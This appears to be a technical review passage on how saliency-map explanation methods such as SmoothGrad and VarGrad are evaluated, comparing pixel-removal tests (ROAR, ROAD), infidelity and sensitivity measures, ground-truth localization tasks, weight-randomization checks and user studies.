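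Conference reviewers of Hooker and colleagues' paper raised this possibility in 2019. Two of them suggested testing a coarse method such as Grad-CAM, and one proposed grouping every method's pixels into patches so that all the maps would be equally coarse. A control that removes random solid blocks would also help, because the published random control removes scattered pixels. If random blocks lowered accuracy nearly as much as VarGrad, most of VarGrad's advantage would come from the shape of the regions it removes. The variants would have to choose their blocks well to beat that control, so beating it would be much better evidence that they had found something specific.

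Another reviewer objected that ROAR does not test the model a user wants to explain, because it trains many new ones. The reviewer gave the example of digit images with a decoy in the corner that reveals the class. If a network relies only on the decoy, a faithful map highlights the corner. But once the corner is removed, a new network learns to use the digit instead and loses little accuracy, so ROAR would give this correct map a poor score.

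Hooker and colleagues accept that stable accuracy is ambiguous, since the removed pixels may have been useless or redundant. They argue that a large fall is easier to interpret, because the removed inputs were then very likely also informative to the original network. Testing several removal levels helps with redundancy, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is removed. In the decoy example, however, that drop would come when the digit is removed, although the original network never used it. ROAR is better suited to finding where a dataset's information lies than which part of it a particular network uses.

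### When the holes reveal the class

Filling every deleted pixel with the same colour also leaves a visible outline. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that a retrained network can read the class from this outline. Let C be the class, M the pattern of deleted pixels and x′ the altered image. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one quantity tells us about another. The information that a retrained network can use is

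I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The term I(C; x′ | M) is the information in the surviving pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. I(C; M) is the information in the shape of the holes. The last term is the information that shape would add for someone who had already seen the altered image. It cancels I(C; M) only if the holes can't be detected in that image.

Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and a perfect map marks the object. After deletion, the surviving pixels show only plain background, so they contribute 0 bits. The position of the hole gives the answer, so it contributes 1 bit. If the hole is a solid grey patch, the last term is 0 and the total is 1 bit. The retrained network then makes no errors, so the perfect map gets the worst possible ROAR score. If the filling hides the hole completely, the last term is 1 bit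 and the total is 0, as it should be.

To measure how much real maps leak about the class, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the patterns of deleted pixels, with no image content. With patterns from Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.5 per cent on the full images. A small network could also tell filled pixels from original ones almost perfectly when they were filled with a fixed colour.

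Leakage keeps accuracy high after retraining, so it lowers a map's score when the test removes important pixels and raises it when the test keeps them. SmoothGrad fits this pattern in the results of Hooker and colleagues, coming last in the removal test and first in the test that keeps the top tenth of pixels. The sign of the gradient could produce the same pattern, and their experiments cannot separate the two causes. Leakage cannot explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well in the removal test, because it would have raised their accuracies.

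### ROAD and the reversed ranking

ROAD (remove and debias) is meant to make deleted pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If some neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds slight random noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

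On CIFAR-10, changing how the removed pixels were filled in altered the ranking of the four methods built on Integrated Gradients. The rankings below are from retrained networks and run from best to worst.

| Filling | Most important pixels removed first | Least important pixels removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | No smoothing, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad, no smoothing, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |
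| Noisy average of neighbours | SmoothGrad, no smoothing, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | SmoothGrad, no smoothing, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |

With the new filling, SmoothGrad went from worst to best in the removal test, and the two removal orders agreed. When the smoothed map determined the removal order and the fixed colour filled the gaps, accuracy was 74.94 per cent with a tenth of the pixels removed and 74.95 per cent with half removed, which fits a network that uses the outline. With the new filling, accuracy was 69.72 per cent with a tenth removed and 67.52 per cent with half removed.

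The new filling raised the rank correlation between the two removal orders across all eight methods from −0.01 to 0.61, where 1 means identical rankings. It also made the altered images look more familiar, so rankings with and without retraining became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

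The reversal does not hold for every kind of map. Among the methods built on guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad-Squared was one of the best under ROAD. The paper lists VarGrad for guided backpropagation among the best methods in one sentence and among the poor ones in another, so its ranking is unclear. The comparison did not include the plain gradient.

Results on the larger photographs of Food-101 were also weaker. With retraining, the correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.26 to 0.26. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, it fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and note that the methods' curves are often very close on this dataset. But a correlation near zero means that the ranking on Food-101 depends on whether the test removes the most or least relevant pixels first. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since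 one map might be good at finding relevant pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones.

The new filling also doesn't remove the advantage of solid blocks. Averaging the neighbouring pixels restores a scattered hole almost correctly but turns a large block into a blur. A more elaborate filling uses a network trained to generate missing image content. It produces sharper pictures but can add features that weren't in the original, such as new markings on a dog in one example.

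Recent studies differ in how they delete pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a deletion score for SmoothGrad on vision transformers, but removes the least relevant pixels first. A larger area under the curve is therefore better, whereas in *Back to the Baseline* a smaller one is better. The 2026 paper also replaces pixels with the channel mean, stops at 90 per cent and tracks the class probability, while *Back to the Baseline* tracks the logit. It runs ROAD in both removal orders, which is sensible given the Food-101 results. Readers cannot compare SmoothGrad's deletion scores across papers without checking these choices.

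Some new methods are trained to do well on the deletion and insertion scores. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps that do well on smooth approximations of these scores. Such a method has an advantage over SmoothGrad in any comparison that uses the same scores and the same rule for replacing pixels. Doing better in that comparison is weak evidence that its maps are more faithful, unless it also does better when the pixels are changed in a different way.

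### Infidelity and sensitivity

A map of signed gradients makes numerical predictions, and rankings throw these away. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the predictions directly, using the original network. Let Φ be the map, f the class score and I a random change that the tester subtracts from the image. Infidelity is the mean squared error of the map's prediction:

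INFD(Φ) = E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

I · Φ is the map's predicted fall in the score, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better. Infidelity is unrelated to Ye and Farnia's fidelity error, which does not test predictions.

The map with the lowest infidelity depends on the changes the tester chooses. For tiny changes to one pixel at a time, it is the plain gradient. For Gaussian changes of standard deviation σ, finding it is the same least-squares problem as fitting a line to the model's scores on the noisy inputs, and the solution is the expected SmoothGrad map at that σ. SmoothGrad with enough copies therefore does at least as well as the plain gradient on this version of the test.

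Max-sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly:

SENS(Φ) = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all images y within distance r of x

A map that ignores the image gets a perfect score of zero, so this number means little without the infidelity beside it.

Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing cannot raise the max-sensitivity above its average over the neighbourhood. Their theorem on infidelity needs more conditions. It states that the infidelity of the smoothed map is at most

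C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the unsmoothed maps nearby. C₁ is small when the network responds to the test changes in much the same way at neighbouring images, compared with how badly the unsmoothed maps predict those responses. C₂ is small when the maps' errors have different signs at different neighbours, so that averaging cancels them.

The paper states the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2 (about 0.71), but the bound is meaningful only when C₁ is below 0.25. Above that, the denominator is negative, which makes the bound negative, and infidelity cannot be negative. The theorem guarantees an improvement over the neighbourhood average only if C₂ is also at most 1 − 2√C₁, which is 0.6 when C₁ = 0.04. It gives conditions under which smoothing helps but does not show that real networks meet them.

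A staircase-like function from the paper's appendix illustrates the favourable case. Its value at (20, 11.9) is 16, and raising the second input to 15.9 raises the value to 18. But the gradient at the starting point is (1, 0), which wrongly suggests that the second input has no effect. The gradient flips between (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the inputs change, and its average over a very large region is close to (0.5, 0.5). That average correctly predicts a rise of 0.5 × 4 = 2.

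### How much smoothing improved the two measures

In their 2019 experiments, Yeh and colleagues averaged over 200 noisy copies of each image, using uniform noise between −0.2 and 0.2 (a standard deviation of about 0.12). On MNIST, they tested the maps by replacing the whole image with noise around a black background. On all three datasets, they also tested the maps by blacking out random squares, and for this test they multiplied each map by the image. The table shows averages over 50 images for the plain gradient.

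| Data and test change | Max-sensitivity, raw → smoothed | Infidelity, raw → smoothed | Infidelity of the map optimised for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noisy background | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 | 0.51 |
| MNIST, squares | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, squares | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 | 2.27 |
| ImageNet, squares | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.04 |

Infidelity fell by 55 per cent in the first row, but by only 13 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 4 per cent on ImageNet. At the precision of the paper's table, smoothing did not change the gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 or the infidelity of guided backpropagation on ImageNet, so the paper's claim that smoothing improved both measures for every method and dataset is slightly too strong. Smoothed maps remained far from the optimum in every row.

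Before scoring infidelity, the researchers multiplied each map by the constant that gave it the best score. The shrinkage that averaging causes therefore doesn't affect the scores, so the improvements come from the pattern of the map.

As the noise on MNIST was widened from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. Smoothing helped less in a network trained to resist adversarial examples, where infidelity was already low. On the squares test, it lowered the gradient's infidelity from 2.42 to 1.88 for an ordinary MNIST network, but only from 0.36 to 0.35 for the robust one.

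### Why SmoothGrad can pass one test and fail the other

SmoothGrad does better than the plain gradient on infidelity but worse on ROAR. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. Infidelity measures how well the map predicts the change in the existing network's score when the input is changed. ROAR checks whether a new network can still recognise the class after the top-ranked pixels have been removed.

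For the score 5x₁ − 5x₃, SmoothGrad has better infidelity than SmoothGrad-Squared but ranks the inputs worse for removal. SmoothGrad returns (5, 0, −5), which predicts every change in the score exactly, so its infidelity is zero. SmoothGrad-Squared returns (25, 0, 25), which loses the minus sign needed for prediction. If the test changes each input independently with variance 1, the best scaling constant for this map is zero, and its infidelity is 50, the same as for a blank map. When the inputs are ranked for removal, SmoothGrad-Squared correctly puts x₁ and x₃ ahead of x₂, while SmoothGrad puts x₃ last because its value is negative.

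The tests can also disagree when different pixels carry redundant information. In the decoy example, a map that marks only the corner can predict the original network's responses perfectly and still get a poor ROAR score, because the retrained network can use other pixels instead.

The choice of map should therefore depend on its use. Someone who wants to know whether brightening a region would raise or lower this network's score needs the signed average. SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad is better for finding the region whose removal hides the class from any network, but neither can predict the direction of a change. Yeh and colleagues did not measure the infidelity of these two variants.

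## Tests with known answers, randomized networks and human users

Deletion, retraining and infidelity tests all alter the image, so their results depend partly on how a network responds to images unlike its training images. Some researchers instead leave the image unaltered and choose a task where they already know which part of the image contains the answer, so they can check whether the map highlights that part.

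### Questions about synthetic scenes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tests explanation methods on 10,000 computer-generated pictures, each containing three to ten objects. A network answers questions about the pictures, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The answer to each of 39,761 simple questions depends on a single object, and the rendering software records which pixels belong to it. Different questions about the same picture concern different objects, so a method cannot do well by highlighting every object.

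The 2020 experiments used a Relation Network, which combines the question with information from pairs of places in the image. It answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly, and the researchers scored only the maps for correct answers. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that lies on the target object. If the object covers K pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the map's K brightest pixels that lie on it. A random ranking would score about 0.03, since the average target covers 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels.

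The researchers tried several versions of each method and reported the best one for each measure. For mass accuracy, the best version of SmoothGrad averaged squared gradients, which makes it SmoothGrad-Squared. For rank accuracy, the best version averaged signed gradients and then took absolute values, as the 2017 paper did to display its results for photographs.

| Questions and region | Mass: squared gradient | Mass: SmoothGrad-Squared | Mass: VarGrad | Rank: plain gradient | Rank: SmoothGrad | Rank: VarGrad |
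|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, target object | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Simple, about colour, target object | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Simple, target larger than 1,000 pixels | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Simple, any object | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Complex, objects the question singles out | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

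Smoothing improved both scores on the simple questions. Some of the gain comes from removing specks on the background, which carries no information in these pictures. The share of the map's brightness on any object rose from 0.66 to 0.73, and this alone would have raised the target's share from 0.49 to about 0.54. The target's share rose to 0.60, so smoothing also moved brightness from the wrong objects to the right one, which is stronger evidence of more than a cosmetic improvement.

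But the gain depends heavily on the settings. The best results came from 300 copies and only 5 per cent noise. With at most 100 copies and at least 10 per cent noise, a range that includes the 2017 recommendations, the smoothed methods lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy and 0.08 in rank accuracy. SmoothGrad-Squared would then score at most 0.50 for mass accuracy, compared with 0.49 for a single squared gradient. The researchers found the better settings by using the known answers, which aren't available for ordinary photographs.

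Results also varied a lot around the averages. Smoothing slightly lowered mass accuracy for large targets, and the gain for complex questions was small. In one picture, the network correctly identified the material of a large ball. The share of the map that fell on the ball was 3 per cent for SmoothGrad-Squared, 25 per cent for the squared gradient and 98 per cent for Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). LRP was the best method overall on the simple questions, with a mass accuracy of 0.85 and a rank accuracy of 0.72.

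Mass accuracy depends almost entirely on the brightest pixels, because the researchers squared the values again when they combined the three colour channels. A pixel with twice the typical gradient therefore counts 16 times as much. The researchers treated all three maps in the table this way, so the comparison between them is fair.

### Word alignment in translation

Translation provides a similar test for text. A translation network produces its output one word at a time, and bilingual people can mark which source word each output word translates. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether gradients recover these links.

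They computed the gradient of an output word's probability with respect to each source word's embedding, multiplied it by the embedding entry by entry, and added up the products. The predicted link is to the source word with the highest total. For SmoothGrad, they repeated the calculation 30 times with noise (σ = 0.15) added to the embeddings and averaged the totals.

The table gives error rates for German to English, with the networks made to reproduce a human translation. An error rate of zero means that the predicted links match the human ones perfectly. Such links usually come from attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that set how much each source position contributes to the next output word. As a control, Ding and colleagues also averaged these weights over noisy copies of the input.

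| Network | Attention | Attention averaged over noise | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 38.5 | 40.2 | 33.1 | 27.3 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 42.8 | 47.3 | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| Transformer | 53.4 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 36.4 |

Smoothing more than halved the Transformer's error, taking the gradient from much less accurate than the attention weights to much more accurate. In the control, averaging over noise made the attention weights worse in all three rows, so it does not improve every set of links. The convolutional network with SmoothGrad did slightly better than fast-align, a program built for word alignment, which scored 28.4.

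Ding and colleagues chose the noise level and number of copies using 30 of the test sentences, which could have made the results look better than they should. But they tuned these settings only for the German-to-English Transformer, and the same settings cut the Romanian-to-English Transformer's error from 74.6 to 41.2.

This is better evidence than the 2017 photographs that smoothing does more than make a picture look cleaner, because the score depends only on which source word ranks first and no one has to judge a picture. In one sentence, the plain gradient gave "wir" a very low score for its translation "we", and smoothing moved it to first place. Too much noise made the links between words almost random.

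Results were less consistent with a second word score, which takes the mean absolute value of the gradient's entries in each noisy copy and then averages over the copies. Smoothing again reduced the Transformer's error, from 51.1 to 36.4, but it barely helped the LSTM and raised the convolutional network's error from 39.0 to 40.7. Ding and colleagues attribute the weaker links to the missing sign. In one example, the German word "nur" ("only") made the output "should" much less likely. The absolute score links the two words, whereas the signed score does not.

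Human links are also an imperfect standard for judging maps. In "Der Tisch ist alt, aber er ist stabil" ("The table is old, but it is sturdy"), people link "it" to "er". But a network also needs the word "Tisch" to choose between "it" and "he", so a faithful map might rank "Tisch" first and be marked wrong. Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for explanation methods, and suggest simpler tasks with clear answers, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject.

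### Abnormalities in chest X-rays

SmoothGrad did much worse on medical images. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight kinds of map on networks that detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) or pneumonia. They compared each map with the diseased areas marked in the datasets, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when the map ranks every diseased pixel above all the others.

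For comparison, they averaged the marked regions from earlier patients into a single mask and used it for every new patient. This mask contains no information about the new patient, yet it located both diseases better than the plain gradient or SmoothGrad. For pneumothorax it scored 0.142, while a network trained to outline the disease scored 0.404.

SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient in a comparison of trained and random networks. The plain gradient located both pneumothorax and pneumonia better in a trained network than in one with random weights. SmoothGrad showed no such difference for pneumothorax, and it located pneumonia better in the network with random weights.

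SmoothGrad maps also had the lowest similarity between two separately trained networks, with an SSIM of 0.176 for pneumothorax and 0.270 for pneumonia. In Ye and Farnia's ImageNet results, by contrast, smoothing made the maps of different networks more similar. However, Arun and colleagues describe SmoothGrad as also applying Gaussian smoothing to the finished maps, which the 2017 method does not do.

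A low localization score does not prove that a map is wrong, because the network may not use the diseased region. Doctors treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, and a network can learn to predict pneumothorax from the tube. Much of the tube may lie outside the marked region, so a map that correctly highlights it gets a poor score. Similarly, a network could predict pneumonia from signs that the patient is in hospital, such as an image from a portable X-ray machine.

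In one synthetic scene, the network gave the colour of a yellow rubber ball as brown. The maps suggest that it based this answer on a brown cylinder, and every explanation method scored 0.0 because its map highlighted no part of the ball. Those zeros are probably evidence that the maps were right, which is why the researchers excluded questions the network answered wrongly from their averages.

However, cues outside the diseased regions do not fully explain SmoothGrad's results on X-rays. The plain gradient located the disease better on the same trained networks than on networks with random weights. If the trained networks had not used the diseased regions, the plain gradient should have lost that advantage too. This suggests that smoothing removed some useful information, but it is not conclusive because the two maps describe the effects of different sizes of change to the input.

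### Scrambling the weights

A comparison with a random network can also test a map without a marked region. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map after each step. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others as trained. Randomizing weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects this learning should change.

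A second version of the test shuffles the training labels at random. A network is trained on the shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. It cannot have learned any real connection between pictures and classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both versions. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers scrambled. SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially in the label test, as the plain gradient's did. The paper includes plots of VarGrad in its appendix but no conclusion about it.

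On a linear score, SmoothGrad would pass the weight test, but VarGrad would fail because its map is always zero. In a ReLU network, VarGrad's map does depend on the weights, but that does not guarantee it will change enough to pass.

A map that stays the same when the weights change completely cannot explain what those weights do, so passing the randomization test is necessary for many uses. It is far from sufficient, because a program that drew random pixels and used the weights only to seed its random number generator would pass easily.

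In the X-ray study, a less artificial example, SmoothGrad passed the weight test on pneumonia because its maps changed when the researchers randomized the network's weights. Yet on the same dataset, maps from a random network located the disease better than maps from the trained one. The test detects changes in a map but doesn't measure how good the original was.

### How much change is enough

In the one-layer network of Adebayo and colleagues, even a random filter gives gradient and SmoothGrad maps that trace edges. Maps made before and after randomizing a network's weights can therefore look alike just because they come from the same image, so the randomization test needs a threshold for how much similarity to allow.

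Arun and colleagues set a threshold for passing the randomization test by comparing 50 random pairs of maps from different X-rays. A method passes if scrambling the network changes its map at least as much as switching to another patient's image does. By this standard, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both failed on pneumothorax and passed on pneumonia. Guided backpropagation passed on both, although it had failed in 2018. The result therefore depends on the data, the network and the measure of similarity as well as on the explanation method.

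The threshold may also be too strict for maps that follow edges. Two patients' X-rays have edges in different places, but randomizing the network doesn't move the edges in a single X-ray. A method could fail because of these shared edges even if its map had lost everything that came from training.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* criticises the test more broadly. On its synthetic scenes, the methods ranked in almost the reverse of the 2018 order. Guided backpropagation was among the best, with a mass accuracy of 0.58, while Grad-CAM scored 0.09. The researchers suspect that randomization tests are too far removed from the task the network performs and that changing the weights introduces artefacts.

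Their results show that guided backpropagation does more than detect edges in that network. It put 0.72 of its map on objects and 0.58 on the target, so about 80 per cent of what fell on objects fell on the target. The target makes up only about a sixth of the object pixels on average, and an edge detector could not favour it this way because it does not use the question.

This shows that a failure on one network should not disqualify a method everywhere, but it doesn't refute the 2018 result, which concerned different networks. Randomizing the Relation Network itself and checking whether the maps still find the target would test the disagreement directly. SmoothGrad's results conflict less, since its maps changed when they should have in 2018 and its scores on the synthetic scenes were middling.

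### Whether maps help people predict a network

Heatmaps are meant for people, so one test is whether studying them helps someone understand the network better. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. Each method's usefulness varied widely between scenarios, so a benefit in one is weak evidence of a benefit in another. They conclude that people need different kinds of information about a network, rather than higher scores for existing heatmaps.

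Asking people to predict a network's output is a stricter test of a saliency map than asking whether they approve of it, because their predictions can be checked against the actual output. A map unrelated to the network won't help them predict, however attractive it looks. The experiment still needs a control group that sees only the images, since people can often guess a classifier's answer by recognising the object.

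Users' success at predicting a model's behavior doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation when the classifier is wrong. Users would quickly learn to predict the classifier's errors from these highlights, even though the highlights are unrelated to its reasoning. A faithful map can also be too speckled for anyone to use, and smoothing might then improve people's predictions by making the same information easier to read.

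Ratings of trust are much weaker evidence. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) reviews SmoothGrad alongside LIME and SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features. It cites experiments in which people tended to believe an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random. In the 2026 study by Bhusal and colleagues, clearer maps also raised trust in less accurate networks.

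A better test of an explanation is whether it helps people do a task. In one experiment that Galinkin describes, participants edited hotel reviews to make BERT, a transformer for text, less confident in its classification while keeping the meaning clear to a human reader. Explanations from LIME and Integrated Gradients did not help them, but the weights of a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT did. The result is discouraging for SmoothGrad's close relatives, though the experiment did not test SmoothGrad itself.

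Arun and colleagues point to a similar gap in medicine. They cite one study in which heatmaps did not improve clinicians' readings beyond what the network's prediction alone achieved, and another in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly.

### Finding a cue nobody has thought of

Developers often use heatmaps to check whether a network relies on something it shouldn't, such as the snow behind a husky. They can test a cue they suspect by removing it from the image, so a heatmap is most useful when it reveals a cue they hadn't thought of.

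Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted artificial cues in training images and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them. They then assessed three kinds of explanation, including heatmaps, assuming the user does not know the cue. All three were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps could also make a network appear to rely on a cue when it did not.

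Blur can cause SmoothGrad to miss a region that affects the score. Suppose a score measures the sharpness of a background by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels in each row. If the background is a single even colour, all the differences are zero and so is the gradient. The gradients of the noisy copies cancel on average, so SmoothGrad also gives zero. The background therefore looks irrelevant, although adding texture to it would raise the score.

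SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both give 24σ² for this score at every pixel away from the ends of a row, so their maps would highlight the whole background evenly. A viewer could tell that the background matters but not that its sharpness does, because a heatmap shows locations, not properties of the texture there such as blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing very different kinds of explanation on this task. The two conclusions are easier to reconcile given that a statistical measure can detect a consistent difference between the maps of two networks that a person looking at a single map would miss.

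### How a map that ignores the network would score

A program could outline the most conspicuous object in every image without using the network. Its maps would be perfectly clear but entirely unfaithful, so a test on which it scores well is measuring clarity. It would score well on visual inspection, which the 2017 SmoothGrad paper used, and on ratings of trust.

This program would also score well on localization tests with ordinary photographs, because the label usually names the conspicuous object. Networks often use that object too, so a faithful map may score just as well, and the test cannot distinguish the two. The X-ray results have the same weakness, since a fixed mask that ignores both patient and network beat SmoothGrad. Word alignment is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem, but when two languages have similar word order, linking words by position alone would get many links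 right.

The program would do badly on the synthetic scenes. Even if it outlined every object, only about a sixth of its map would fall on the target, compared with 60% of SmoothGrad-Squared's. Of the localization tests, CLEVR-XAI therefore comes closest to measuring faithfulness, particularly on questions about colour, where the answer can only come from the object itself.

The randomization test would reject the program, because its maps stay the same when the weights are randomized, but it would accept the random pixels seeded by the weights, which are neither clear nor faithful. The test can rule out some unfaithful maps, but it doesn't measure how good the remaining ones are.

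When people use a map to predict the network's output, their success depends on both how much information the map carries about the network and how well they can read it. Planted cues test faithfulness more directly, provided that the experiment includes networks that don't rely on the cue. Otherwise, a map that was bright everywhere would count as having found every cue.
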